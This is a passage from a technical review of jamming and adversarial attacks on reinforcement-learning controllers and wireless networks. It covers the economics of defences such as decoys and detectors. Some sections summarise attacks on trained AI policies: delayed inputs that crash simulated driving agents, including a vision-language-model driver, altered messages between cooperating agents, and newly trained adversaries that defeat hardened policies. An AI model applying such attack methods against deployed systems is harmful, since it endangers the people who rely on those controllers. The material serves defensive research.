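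The cart gives the clearest experimental support. Its LQR controller sends a command every 0.04 seconds, and crashing it takes 0.876 seconds of jamming, which blocks about 22 commands. The controller with the highest communication weight normally sends a command every 0.316 seconds, and crashing it takes 0.396 seconds of jamming, which blocks only one or two.

Saving communication also made the controllers vulnerable to a cruder attack, the periodic jammer. It never crashed the cart under LQR control and rarely crashed the pendulum, but it crashed both machines every time under all six trained controllers. The cart's medium-weight controller, one of the six, crashed in 31% of episodes even without jamming, so its low figures partly reflect a poor controller.

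A lower sending rate does not explain all of the results. On the pendulum, the trained controllers took about as much jamming to crash as LQR did. On the quadrotor, the least jamming that caused a crash was between 0.60 and 0.65 seconds for the trained controllers and 0.755 seconds for LQR. The trained controller that sent most often took the least jamming to crash. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the structure of a controller's policy matters more than its average sending rate.

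Jamming time may also overstate how much an attacker must transmit to disrupt a controller that sends rarely. Cetinkaya and colleagues point out that if transmission times are predictable, a jammer can block every message with very short bursts. Random transmission times remove this advantage. In one setting they describe, devices try to agree on a common value, and random timing guarantees that they approach agreement as long as the jammer transmits less than 100% of the time in the long run.

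In another defence they describe, the controller sends a series of planned future commands, which the machine stores and uses when the link fails, instead of holding an outdated one. With a large enough store, the system can stay stable under far more jamming. Haroon and colleagues do not test a controller with such a store, so their jamming times may not apply to systems that have one.

### Timing attacks on other trained policies

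Researchers studied when to attack RL policies before they applied the idea to jamming. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with showing that small changes to a policy's inputs at critical moments can lead it onto a worse trajectory. *Less is More* (2024) states that such moments are rare in driving and that frequent attacks are easier to detect.

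*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) trains an attacker to delay a simulated car's inputs. At each step, the attacker can replace either the camera image or the speed and route data with a version from ten steps earlier. Like jamming, this makes a trained policy act on old information. The attacker can attack up to 30 times in an episode of up to 50 steps, with no penalty for each attack.

Against a driving policy trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, the attacker caused collisions in 35.6% of episodes, with an average of 24.2 attacks per episode. The best alternative, which altered the inputs directly and also learned when to attack, caused collisions in 16.8% with 29.4 attacks. With random delays, the average was 29.5 attacks, but collisions occurred in only 4.0% of episodes, fewer than the 6.8% without an attack. For each collision above that no-attack rate, the trained attacker used about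 84 attacks and the best alternative about 290.

A collision ends the episode, so a more successful attacker has fewer chances to attack. The smaller number of attacks per episode therefore does not show that the attacker was holding attacks back. The average of 24.2 would result if the attacker used all 30 attacks whenever it failed and about 14 when it succeeded.

The advantage also depended on which policy was attacked. Against a policy trained with another algorithm, SAC, the trained delays had a collision rate of 18.2% and the alternative 16.8%. Against a third policy, the alternative did better, with a rate of 32.2% compared with 18.6%. Against a driving policy built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, the trained delays caused collisions in 62% of episodes and the other attacks in at most 2%.

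When several agents depend on each other's messages, an attacker also has to choose which agent and which messages to attack. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) alters the messages one agent receives, using full knowledge of the agents' policies. It attacks at the steps where small changes to the messages should have the greatest effect. Its methods improved on simpler attacks in half of 30 scenarios, which combined five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack rates.

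Attacking more often sometimes did less harm. In a traffic task with up to 20 agents, one of the paper's methods caused an average of 18.0 collisions when it attacked about half of the steps, but 14.1 when it attacked about three quarters. The more frequent attack is therefore off the cost–damage curve. An older timing rule, which attacks when an agent estimates the largest difference between its best and worst actions, caused more collisions at the higher rate, 22.0 compared with 15.2.

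Some attacks helped the victims. In a navigation task, agents that shared their observations earned a reward of 1.56 without interference and about 2.0 under several of the attacks at the lowest attack rate. Standen and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on a mediocre policy and that the altered messages pushed them into better actions. Counting every altered message as damage would therefore misclassify these attacks as successes.

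Learning to communicate with only four possible messages made agents much harder to harm. In the large traffic task, no attack on these agents caused more than 0.67 collisions on average, compared with up to 22.0 when agents shared their full observations. This may be because they relied less on the messages they received, whereas the controllers that sent fewer commands still depended on each one.

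## Decoys that make a jammer waste its power

The jammers in the previous section attacked only signals that the victim needed. A defender can also transmit decoys, which carry no data but look to the jammer like real traffic. Each unit of power still costs the jammer the same amount, but the power it uses on decoys does no damage.

In the worked example from the start of the report, suppose the defender transmits three decoys for every real signal. The jammer cannot tell decoys from real signals, so it spreads its power evenly and only a quarter of it reaches real signals. The jammer now needs four times as much power to do the same damage. This has the same effect as raising the resistance k from 1 to 4, which reduces the damage by a quarter and the jammer's payoff by nearly half.

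The defender would need 24 decoys per real signal (k = 25) to make every attack unprofitable. The first decoy reduces the damage by about 8, and the 24th by only about 2. If the defender loses as much from the damage as the attacker gains, and each decoy costs more than about 2, the defender should use fewer than 24 and accept some jamming.

### Decoys on unused parts of a network

*Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Salehi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests decoys in a simulated 5G network split into two slices, one that needs high throughput and one that needs low latency. An RL agent assigns resource blocks to the slices and passes what it learns to a second agent, so jamming that misleads the first also harms the second.

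The jammer cannot read the network's control messages. It measures the power on each block to work out which blocks are in use, and then jams those. It also uses RL, and its reward is

ω₁·L + ω₂·E,

where L is the victim's signal quality under jamming, E is the energy the jammer uses, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. With positive weights, this formula would reward the jammer for leaving the signal clear and for wasting energy. It makes sense only if both weights are negative, which gives it the same form as the payoff in the reflecting-surface model of Tang and colleagues. Salehi and colleagues do not give the weights, so their results cannot show what price of energy would make the jammer stop.

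They first try a defence from the earlier slicing study, in which the base station stops learning during an attack. This does little against the RL jammer, which keeps hitting the blocks in use whether or not the base station is learning. Their own defence uses an extra antenna to transmit decoy signals on unused blocks. Another RL agent chooses the decoy blocks based on which blocks are in use and which the jammer has been hitting.

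According to the paper's abstract, the attack reduces throughput by 50% and increases latency by 60%. Adding decoys improves throughput by 80% and cuts latency by 70%, compared with the attack alone. The latency figures conflict with Salehi and colleagues' statement that performance with decoys stays below the level without an attack. Taken literally, they give 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, which would be less than half the normal latency. The throughput figures for a simpler jammer conflict with that statement too, because the jammer reduces throughput by 27% and a 91% improvement would bring it to 139% of normal.

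The figures are consistent with each other if they measure the share of the damage that the decoys remove. The table uses this interpretation and expresses damage as a percentage of normal performance.

| Jammer | Throughput lost, no defence | Throughput lost, decoys | Latency added, no defence | Latency added, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 54% | 11% | 60% | 18% |
| Simpler | 27% | 2% | 36% | 6% |

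If the RL jammer uses the same energy in both cases, decoys reduce its throughput damage per unit of energy by 80%, and its break-even price of energy falls by the same proportion. Without a defence, the RL jammer destroys 27 percentage points more throughput than the simpler one, but with decoys the difference is about 8 points, so an attacker has less reason to pay for the extra training.

### What the decoys cost the defender

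The decoy antenna's power use is the sum of the power on all the decoy blocks. Salehi and colleagues give this formula but no total, and they assume the defender has enough energy. The defending agent's reward is the network's average signal quality, with no penalty for decoys, so the agent isn't trained to use them sparingly. The agent also needs up-to-date information on which blocks the jammer is hitting and a long period of training against that jammer.

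Decoys need empty resource blocks, and a fully loaded network has none. Spare blocks could also be more useful if kept for traffic that needs a fast response. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) reserves blocks this way. It finds that jamming creates a backlog of data that keeps latency too high, especially when some users have inefficient connections. Decoys can prevent some of the jamming, but they add no capacity for clearing the backlog.

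The defender's loss is easier to see when it gives up a whole channel. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that lures the jammer onto one channel while users communicate on the others. With one user and three channels, the receiver gets more than 50% of the signal power it could get without a jammer. This share rises with more users and channels.

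### Using the jammer as a power supply

A decoy can also make the jammer's power useful to the victim. *Borrowing Arrows with Thatched Boats* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) simulates a small battery-powered device facing a reactive jammer. The device briefly sends a fake transmission. If the jammer responds, the device can harvest energy from the jamming signal or use the signal to send data through ambient backscatter, which means switching its antenna between reflecting and absorbing the signal. The receiver reads the two states as ones and zeros. Backscatter takes very little energy because the device generates no signal of its own.

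A fake transmission uses one unit of energy, and a real one uses three units and sends three packets. If the jammer attacks a fake transmission, the device can either harvest three units of energy from the jamming signal or reflect the signal to send one packet. A decoy followed by harvesting gains energy on average only if the jammer responds more than a third of the time.

The results are consistent with this threshold. The device delivers 0.28 packets per time slot when the chance of attack is 10%, and 0.21 when it is 30%. As the chance of attack increases further, throughput rises gradually to 0.31 and then sharply, reaching 0.67 at 90%.

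Decoys seem to contribute almost nothing at the lower attack rates. The device collects an average of 0.3 units of energy per slot from its surroundings, enough to send 0.3 packets. Losing 10% or 30% of those packets to jamming would leave 0.27 or 0.21 per slot, almost exactly the reported figures. At the 90% rate, the device delivers more than twice the 0.3 packets per slot it could send without a jammer. The jammer's damage is negative in this case because the jammer has become the device's main source of energy. This depends on the device being short of energy and close enough to the jammer to harvest a useful amount.

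With decoys, an attacker who can choose how often to attack would do the most damage, about 0.09 packets per slot, by attacking about 30% of the time. Without decoys, attacking 90% of the time would do damage of about 0.27 packets per slot. The decoys therefore lower the maximum damage but hardly change the damage per attack for an occasional attacker, so occasional attacks that were profitable before still are.

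### The jammer's utility when it attacks a decoy

Van Huynh, Hoang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFake*, give the device a second decision. After each decoy, it observes whether and how strongly the jammer has responded, and then chooses between harvesting, reflecting and transmitting at a slower rate. They also define a utility for the jammer, measured in packets:

- **Real transmission:** the jammer gains the number of packets it destroys, or loses the same number if it does not attack.
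- **Decoy:** the jammer gains the number of packets the device could have sent with the energy it spent on the decoy, minus any packets the device then sends or could send later with harvested energy.

The next table applies this utility to the paper's settings. A real transmission carries four packets, and an unjammed decoy leaves time to send three. After a jammed decoy, the device harvests enough energy for two, three or four packets, depending on the jamming power.

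| Device's choice | No jamming | 4 W | 10 W | 15 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real transmission | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoy, then harvest if jammed | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Attacking a decoy at 15 W is worse for the jammer than staying silent. A jammer that could choose its power would always use 4 W, because that destroys a real transmission as completely as 15 W does and gives the device less energy to harvest. The simulated jammer does not choose its power, and makes half of its attacks at 4 W, 30% at 10 W and 20% at 15 W.

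In the simulations, the device's throughput falls slightly as the jammer's average power rises from 1 to 4 W, then increases above 4 W. Van Huynh and colleagues conclude that decoys work even against a jammer with a very high power budget. However, they raise the average power only by making attacks more frequent, with the same mix of power levels. The simulations therefore show that frequent attacks can help the device, but not whether stronger individual attacks do.

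Decoys raise throughput by up to 20 times compared with a device that never uses them. The multiple is high partly because the device without decoys delivers very little when the jammer attacks most of its transmissions.

The utility does not subtract the jammer's own power, but the gain from attacking is the largest power penalty that would still leave an attack worthwhile. If every transmission is real, attacking at 4 W instead of staying silent raises the jammer's utility by 8 packets. If half are decoys, the average gain falls to 4.5 packets. It may fall further when the device is short of energy, because the utility ignores the energy the device uses to send packets after an unjammed decoy.

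Neither simulation shows a jammer running out of power. Both fix the chance of attack in advance, so wasting energy on a decoy doesn't make the jammer less likely to attack the next real transmission. Hoang and colleagues give exhausting the jammer as one reason for using decoys, but the measured benefit comes from harvesting, reflecting and better timing.

### Jammers that recognise decoys

The fake transmissions in these two papers are much shorter than real ones, so a jammer that can listen while it transmits can stop as soon as the decoy ends, leaving the device nothing to harvest or reflect. In *Defeating Super-Reactive Jammers With Deception Strategy*, Van Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) propose that the victim keep transmitting a meaningless signal for as long as it needs to communicate. A small tag beside the transmitter sends the real data by reflecting both this signal and the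 jamming.

In simulations, stronger jamming reduces the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong, because it makes the reflected signal stronger. But the defence is slow and uses energy. The tag sends one bit in the time the transmitter sends 50 symbols, and 20 of every 100 bits are test bits that help the receiver decode the rest. The transmitter has to stay on throughout, and the receiver works much better with several antennas.

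This jammer has unlimited power and always attacks at full strength, so the model cannot show when jamming stops being worthwhile. Van Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary transmission can work better than reflection when the jamming is weak. A jammer might therefore do best at a moderate power, strong enough to drown out ordinary transmission but too weak to carry much reflected data, though they do not test this.

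A jammer that learns could also predict where real traffic will be. Salehi and colleagues warn that their decoys would fail against a jammer whose neural network is large enough to predict how the base station assigns its blocks. *DeepFake* leaves the study of jammers trained with RL to future work.

Later work on harvesting has not filled this gap. In *Turning Threat into Opportunity*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) train a device to harvest or reflect a jamming drone's signal, and find that the device's throughput rises with the average jamming power. The drone, which they call intelligent, does not learn in their simulations, and they too leave more complex jamming strategies to future work. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a jammer whose later behaviour depends on what the transmitter does. The transmitter defends itself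 by learning which power and signal type to use.

Research on computer networks does include an attacker that learns about decoys. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, study honeypots, decoy computers that waste an intruder's effort and record its methods. The attacker sees only whether a computer looks active. Let γ be the share of real computers that look active, G the attacker's net gain from attacking one of these, and L its loss from attacking an active decoy. Attacking everything stops being the best strategy once the share of decoys exceeds

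γG / (γG + L).

If nearly all real targets look active and the attacker loses only the cost of the attack when it hits a decoy, this threshold is close to the blocking threshold from the start of the report, which was 80% for a benefit of 80 and a cost of 16. If the attacker loses a further 40 when it hits a decoy, for example because the victim harvests energy from the attack, the threshold falls to about 53%. Just above the threshold, the attacker still attacks every inactive-looking computer and some of the active-looking ones.

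The model also subtracts the cost of running the decoys, so the defender can use it to find the best share of decoys. Xu, Chen and colleagues prove that if the defender keeps varying the share slightly around this value, an attacker that learns from experience settles into the equilibrium that is best for the defender. Decoys therefore remain somewhat useful even when the attacker knows how common they are. But the proof assumes that activity is the only clue to which computers are decoys, whereas a jammer might also use a signal's length or its place in a predictable schedule.

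## A jammer penalised for being detected: when its reward turns negative

A jammer can lose much more by setting off an alarm than by wasting power on a decoy. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, by Aissou, Chou and Kim, includes a penalty for detection in the jammer's training reward. The jammer's average reward was positive against an existing detector and negative against a new one. This result depends heavily on the size of the penalty and on what a reward of zero means, so it doesn't by itself show that the new detector makes jamming unprofitable.

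### The link, the detector and the channel hop

In the simulation, a transmitter sends packets to a receiver on one of 64 channels. The receiver's detector examines the energy on every channel over a frame of 100 time slots to decide whether someone is jamming. If it detects jamming, the transmitter and receiver hop to another channel for the next frame. Detection comes too late to prevent damage in the frame just examined, unlike blocking in the simple break-even rule from the start of the report.

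Detectors of this kind learn from labelled examples of normal traffic and known types of jamming. A zero-day attack is one missing from those examples. The new detector can add categories while it runs. It converts each frame into a point, so that similar frames lie close together, and gives each known category a centre and a radius. A frame outside the radius of its nearest category may start a new category, but only if two slightly altered copies of the frame also fall outside that radius.

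More aggressive jamming disrupts more packets but is easier to detect. After a hop, the jammer must find the new channel before it can do more damage. It cannot see the detector's decision, so it has to infer one frame late, from the transmitter's behaviour, whether it was detected.

### The reward and the results

The jammer's reward for each frame is

impact − ζ × inferred detection.

Impact is the share of the frame's packets that fail, from 0 to 1. Inferred detection is 1 if the jammer concludes that the detector caught it and 0 otherwise. The weight ζ (zeta) sets how much a detection counts relative to impact. At ζ = 1, one detection cancels the reward for blocking every packet in a frame. The reward has no separate penalty for power, sensing or training, although the jammer's power has an upper limit.

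Aissou and colleagues justify the penalty by the time the jammer spends finding the new channel. But the impact term already reflects that time, because packets get through while the jammer searches. The jammer trains to maximise its reward over many frames, so it would account for this loss even if ζ were zero. The penalty therefore either counts the search time twice or represents another consequence that the paper does not identify.

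The jammer chose from eight combinations of signal type and power. The paper compared it with a bandit jammer, a super-reactive jammer and one that acted at random. It caused the most outages, with an outage probability above 0.8 when the transmitter's signal was at least 15 decibels (about 32 times) stronger than the noise. It also inferred the fewest detections at every signal strength. According to the paper, it was 33% more effective and 67% stealthier than the bandit jammer.

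A jammer can therefore be both more disruptive and harder to detect than its rivals, even though each jammer may have to trade disruption for stealth. The rivals did less damage at the same risk of detection, partly because they did not train to avoid it. Testing a detector only against them would have underestimated the threat, and an even better jammer may exist.

The new detector caught between 86% and 92% of the jamming, compared with 68% to 76% for the existing method. The jammer's average reward was negative against the new detector at every signal strength tested. Aissou and colleagues conclude that the penalty outweighs the gain from disruption under the new detector, and that the existing method does not penalise the jammer to the same extent.

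### Where the sign changes

If the jammer infers detection correctly, its average reward is the impact minus ζ times the detection rate. The reward is zero when

ζ = impact / detection rate.

The table shows the average reward for an impact of 0.8 and detection rates near the middle of the two reported ranges.

| ζ | Existing detector (72%) | New detector (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
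| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 1.2 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| 2.0 | −0.64 | −1.00 |

The jammer's reward changes sign at a penalty ζ of about 0.89 against the new detector and 1.11 against the existing one. The reward is negative against the new detector and positive against the existing one only when ζ is between these values. Both rewards are positive below this range and negative above it. The paper's text does not state the value of ζ.

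These figures are only illustrative, because detection also changes the impact. A better detector makes the transmitter hop more often, which leaves the jammer on an empty channel more of the time. If the impact against the new detector were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the sign of the reward would change at a ζ of about 0.67. If the impact stayed at 0.8 but the jammer noticed only nine in ten detections, the sign would change at about 0.99 instead of 0.89.

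The detection rates are stronger evidence than the sign of the reward. At equal impact, raising detection from 72% to 90% lowers the average reward by 0.18ζ, so the new detector is worse for the jammer at any positive penalty. But this comparison leaves out false alarms. A detector that raised the alarm in every frame would catch all jamming and make the reward negative whenever ζ was above 1, but it would also force the transmitter to hop constantly. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* does not report its detectors' false alarm rates.

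### Why a negative reward is not a loss

The zero point of a training reward can be arbitrary. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy. Suppose the jammer received a bonus of ζ for each frame without an inferred detection, instead of a penalty of ζ for each frame with one. Every reward would rise by ζ and the best policy would stay the same, but the average reward could never be negative. *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (2017) uses a bonus of this kind, giving the jammer a fixed reward when it does not jam the link.

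As in the model of Tang and colleagues, jamming breaks even when it earns as much as staying silent. In the zero-day study, the payoff from silence may not be zero because some packets fail through noise and fading even without jamming. If 10% fail this way and the jammer infers no detections, a silent jammer earns 0.10. In the table, jamming against the existing detector at ζ = 1 earns 0.08, so the jammer would do better to stay silent even though its reward is positive.

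An attacker that can stay silent never has to accept a lower payoff than silence would give it. The eight options in the simulation do not appear to include silence, so a negative reward may mean only that the jammer had to choose among losing attacks. A negative reward does not show that a real attacker would lose money, or what that attacker would do instead.

To show that a detector makes jamming unprofitable, a study should explain where the penalty comes from and test a range of values. It should also let the attacker stay silent, retrain it against the detector, and measure the burden the detector places on the defender.

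### Giving the penalty a source

Detection can penalise a jammer by preventing it from doing further damage. *Optimal Jamming Attack Strategies and Network Defense Policies in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Li, Koutsopoulos and Poovendran, 2010) models a network in which a monitoring node watches for an unusual number of packet collisions. The attack ends when the monitor detects it and a warning gets out of the jammed area. The jammer's total payoff is the number of links it disrupts per slot, multiplied by the time until the attack ends.

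Suppose an aggressive jammer disrupts 10 links per slot for 20 slots, or 200 in total. A milder one disrupts 2 links per slot but lasts 300 slots, or 600 in total. If timing does not matter, the milder attack is three times as valuable. If damage loses 5% of its value with each slot of delay, the aggressive attack is worth about 128 and the milder one about 40. Li and colleagues include this kind of discounting for networks that carry urgent messages.

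In this model, detection prevents future gains but does not take back past ones. It therefore lowers the jammer's payoff, but the payoff stays positive however quickly the network responds, unless the attack has some other cost.

The same applies to a jammer that must search for a new channel. Suppose it blocks a share i of packets in each frame it attacks, has a probability d of detection per frame, and needs s frames to find the transmitter again. Ignoring natural packet losses, its average damage per frame is

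i / (1 + ds).

With an impact of 0.8 and a five-frame search, raising detection from 72% to 90% reduces average damage from 0.174 to 0.145, about 16%. Keeping detection at 72% but doubling the search to ten frames reduces average damage to 0.098, about 44%. In this example, making the hop harder to follow reduces damage more than improving the detector. Neither change makes the attacker's reward negative, because the attacker loses only time by searching.

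If the attacker also loses an amount e in each frame of searching, a detection causes a loss of s × e in addition to the lost damage, which gives a measurable value for ζ. For a five-frame search to justify a ζ of 1, e would have to equal the attacker's gain from blocking 20% of a frame's packets. A much larger penalty would need another source, such as the probability of losing the device multiplied by its value.

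Keeping these costs separate can show which one most affects the result. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a study of software security, takes the value of the systems an attacker has compromised and subtracts the cost of each action and a separate penalty for detection. A jamming model could likewise separate power, search time and the consequences of being caught.

### Testing other penalties and the option to stay silent

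The best attack may change with ζ, so changing ζ in the formula while keeping the attack fixed can give the wrong break-even point. Suppose the jammer can choose between an aggressive attack, with an impact of 0.8 and a detection rate of 90%, and a milder one, with an impact of 0.3 and a detection rate of 20%. The aggressive attack is better until ζ reaches about 0.71. Above that, the milder attack is better, and it remains profitable until ζ reaches 1.5. Testing only the aggressive attack would put the break-even point at 0.89.

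The study therefore needs to retrain the jammer at each value of ζ, with silence as an option. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives a break-even point for a race to find software flaws. The attacker's best effort is zero once

defender's discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v·r / c_A,

where v is the value of a successful attack, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c_A is the cost of a unit of effort. Suppose the right-hand side is 16, and r and the repair rate are both 1. As the discovery rate rises from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, the attacker's best effort goes from 3 to 4, back to 3 and then to zero. The chance of a successful attack falls from 75% to 50%, 25% and zero. As in the worked example, a better defence can at first provoke more effort.

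In one version of the 2017 control game, the jammer can disrupt the channel and reveal itself, or hold off and stay hidden. For some range of the system's states, its best strategy is to choose between the two at random rather than stop jamming altogether.

An attacker can also keep attacking when its average payoff is zero. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, study an attacker that corrupts training data rather than jamming signals. It can choose not to attack, which has a payoff of zero. Let r_A be the attack's success rate without a defence, r_D the rate with one, and c_A and c_D the costs of attacking and defending. If c_A lies between r_D and r_A, and c_D is less than the defence's benefit, both sides randomise. The attack frequency is

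c_D / (r_A − r_D).

Suppose the defence lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.2, attacking costs 0.4 and defending costs 0.15. The attacker then attacks 25% of the time and breaks even on average. The defender still loses an average of 0.2 per round from successful attacks and the cost of defending.

In this game, attacks stop completely only if c_A is at least r_A, so that attacking would bring no net gain even without a defence. If c_A lies between the two success rates, the defender can prevent attacks only by committing to the defence, as in the game of Badia and Gringoli. A study should therefore report how often the attacker attacks as well as its payoff.

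### Retraining the attacker

*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* introduces its jamming tests with a receiver that uses a conventional neural-network detector. It does not say whether the researchers retrained the jammer against the new detector before measuring its reward. If not, the negative reward shows how well the new detector handles a jammer that learned to avoid a different one. A retrained jammer might find an attack that the new detector misses more often.

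*Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in an RL policy for a simulated physical contest, and the opponent won 87% of the time. Training the victim further reduced this to about 10%, but newly trained opponents then won at least as often as the original had. Testing only the original opponent would have greatly overestimated the defence.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same problem in Go-playing systems far stronger than any human. Some of the three defences they tried stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old ones. Unlike an attacker in Go, a jammer is limited by power and radio physics, but testing a defence against a fixed jammer still doesn't show whether it would withstand a newly trained one.

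Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, attacked their own detector for factory Wi-Fi using full knowledge of how it works, and fewer than 2% of these attempts evaded it. In their main comparison, the strongest published attack generator had an average evasion rate of 4.2%, but its rate for one type of jamming was 16.3%. That rate rose to 57.9% when the researchers allowed larger changes to the signal. The highest rate matters more than the average because an attacker would choose the type of jamming that worked best.

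Bouferroum and colleagues argue that these attacks would be either too weak to harm the link or easy to detect. Measuring the damage from each attack that evades detection would test this argument. The evasion tests altered radio measurements in software instead of transmitting, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The tests also assign no penalty to attacking, so they give no break-even point.

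### What detection costs the defender

*CITADEL* reports the figures needed to estimate some of the burden on the defender. The detector caught all the known attacks and 97.1% of the unfamiliar ones, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A full check takes 14.2 milliseconds and 95.9 millijoules of energy on a small graphics processor. A less demanding first check clears about 92% of normal traffic, so the full check runs less often.

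A false-alarm rate of 0.4% can still disrupt the link. A detector that makes a decision every 250 milliseconds makes 14,400 an hour, of which about 58 would be false alarms. Successive decisions use overlapping data, so many of these may belong to the same event. But if each false alarm caused a channel hop, the link would hop about once a minute with no jammer present. The defender needs to compare the disruption from those hops with the damage that detection prevents.

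A defence can also make a system perform worse against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies*, the better of the two retrained victims lost to a normal opponent 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. The other lost most of its ability to play against that opponent.

The defence with the lowest overall cost may therefore allow more damage than another, or leave some attacks profitable. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a future mobile network. Dividing the network into modules gives the defender more places to monitor, but each new interface is another possible way in for attackers. The defender chooses the design and its protections, and the attacker then chooses a route and how much effort to put in.

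| Design | Loss from attacks | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Six modules | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Fifteen modules | 0.97 | 1.14 |

The total gives attack losses a weight of 0.4 and adds the costs of the design and its protections. Splitting the network into 15 modules cuts attack losses by more than half compared with one module, but the extra cost outweighs the benefit. Without monitoring or hardening, the same six-module design has attack losses 31% higher than a single module, so the interfaces help only if the defender protects them.

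### Driving out attackers and raising the value of a new route

Varshney and Wu also examine which attackers would enter at all. They let Θ stand for an attack's yield, which is its expected undetected value per unit of effort. The cost of effort rises with its square, so an attacker facing a better opportunity also works harder. An attacker's best payoff on the known routes is

ν²Θ² / (2c) − F − A,

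where ν reflects how much the attacker values or can exploit a success, and c sets the cost of effort. F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, and A is the expected cost of being identified and facing a response. Because Θ is squared, halving the yield removes three quarters of the gain before fixed costs.

If a defence lowers Θ and nothing else changes, no new attacker becomes profitable and some existing ones may drop out. Varshney and Wu's simulation gives ten types of attacker different fixed costs. Four types are profitable when detectors are at 0.4 times their baseline effectiveness, and none are at twice the baseline. This supports a stronger conclusion about deterrence than a negative training reward does, because attackers in the simulation can stay out if they would lose.

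The calculation covers only known routes. An attacker might instead pay K to find a new one that the defence does not cover. If its yield is Θ_new, this is better than using a known route when

K < ν²(Θ_new² − Θ²) / (2c).

A better defence lowers Θ and so raises the amount worth paying. In the simulation, this amount rises from 0.824 to 1.124 as the last of the ordinary attackers drop out. It rises because the known routes become less attractive, while the new route's yield stays at 1.65.

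The formula assumes that the attacker would otherwise use a known route. Once those routes are unprofitable, it would otherwise stay out, so it must recover its fixed costs as well as K. The next table corrects for this, with ν and c set to 1. At those values, the reported amounts imply that the yield on known routes fell from about 1.04 to 0.69. The first column shows the yield each attacker needs to cover its fixed costs, and the other two show the most it should pay for the new route.

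| Yield needed to break even | Weaker detectors | Stronger detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.65 | 0 | 0 |

The defence gives the largest extra incentive to move towards new routes to attackers with low fixed costs, which were gaining the most from the known routes, and none to attackers that were already staying out. In this model, the defence does shift attackers towards new routes, but for most of them the effect is smaller than the increase from 0.824 to 1.124 suggests.

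For a jammer, a new route could be a form of jamming that the detector has never seen. A detector that recognises new forms quickly would reduce what the attacker gains from finding one, and might leave it less time to recover K. Testing this would require attackers that can pay to develop new methods and can also choose not to jam.

Varshney and Wu say the result shows how incentives change with the defence and is not a prediction. They chose the parameters to produce realistic patterns and did not estimate them from real incidents. They also note that AI could reduce the cost of finding new routes while helping defenders close existing ones. If K fell far enough, attackers that a defence had driven out could return without any change in the defence.

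## Defences whose losses are bounded by what the attacker spends

The break-even points so far depend on numbers that a defender usually has to guess, such as the attacker's price for power or penalty for detection. A defender can avoid guessing by proving that its loss grows slowly with the attacker's spending, whatever the attacker wants. Such a proof gives an upper bound on the cost–damage curve.

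King, Pettie and colleagues (2012), in *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense*, write the upper bound on the defender's spending as ρ(T) + τ, where T is the attacker's total spending and τ is what the defender spends on the task with no attacker present. A defence is useful in this sense if ρ(T) grows more slowly than T.

### Counting collisions as the attack cost

In a multi-player bandit problem, several learners share a set of channels. Each picks one channel per round, and if two pick the same one, they collide and neither gets a reward. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, trace the problem's origin to radios that look for free frequencies, and warn that algorithms for it are still far from usable in real networks.

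Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, add attackers who deliberately collide with the defenders. The attack cost C, which the defenders do not know, is the number of rounds in which an attacker hits at least one defender. Collisions are risky for the attacker because the law protects licensed users of a frequency band, and an intruder faces heavy penalties if those users detect prolonged interference. C is less reliable as a measure of the attacker's energy use, because jamming an empty channel adds nothing to it and hitting ten defenders at once counts the same as hitting one.

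Mahesh and colleagues show that a single attacker can defeat six earlier algorithms, including some designed to resist jammers or selfish users. The attacker causes regret proportional to the horizon H, the total number of rounds, using a number of collisions that grows only as log H. For two of the algorithms, the attacker needs on the order of K² log H collisions, where K is the number of channels. With ten channels and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 collisions if the unknown constant is 1.

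Devices with no separate link can coordinate through deliberate collisions. In an agreed round, a collision stands for 1 and no collision for 0. An attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing a collision, but cannot undo one. Mahesh and colleagues' algorithm, RESYNC, therefore uses 1 to mean "explore again", so the attacker can trigger a false restart but cannot suppress a real one.

RESYNC divides time into long blocks called epochs. While exploring, the defenders rotate through the channels in a fixed order that keeps them on different channels, and they discard any reading spoiled by a collision. If an attacker causes some defenders to explore while others use their chosen channels, all of them explore in the next epoch.

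With N defenders and at least one attack, the expected regret is at most on the order of

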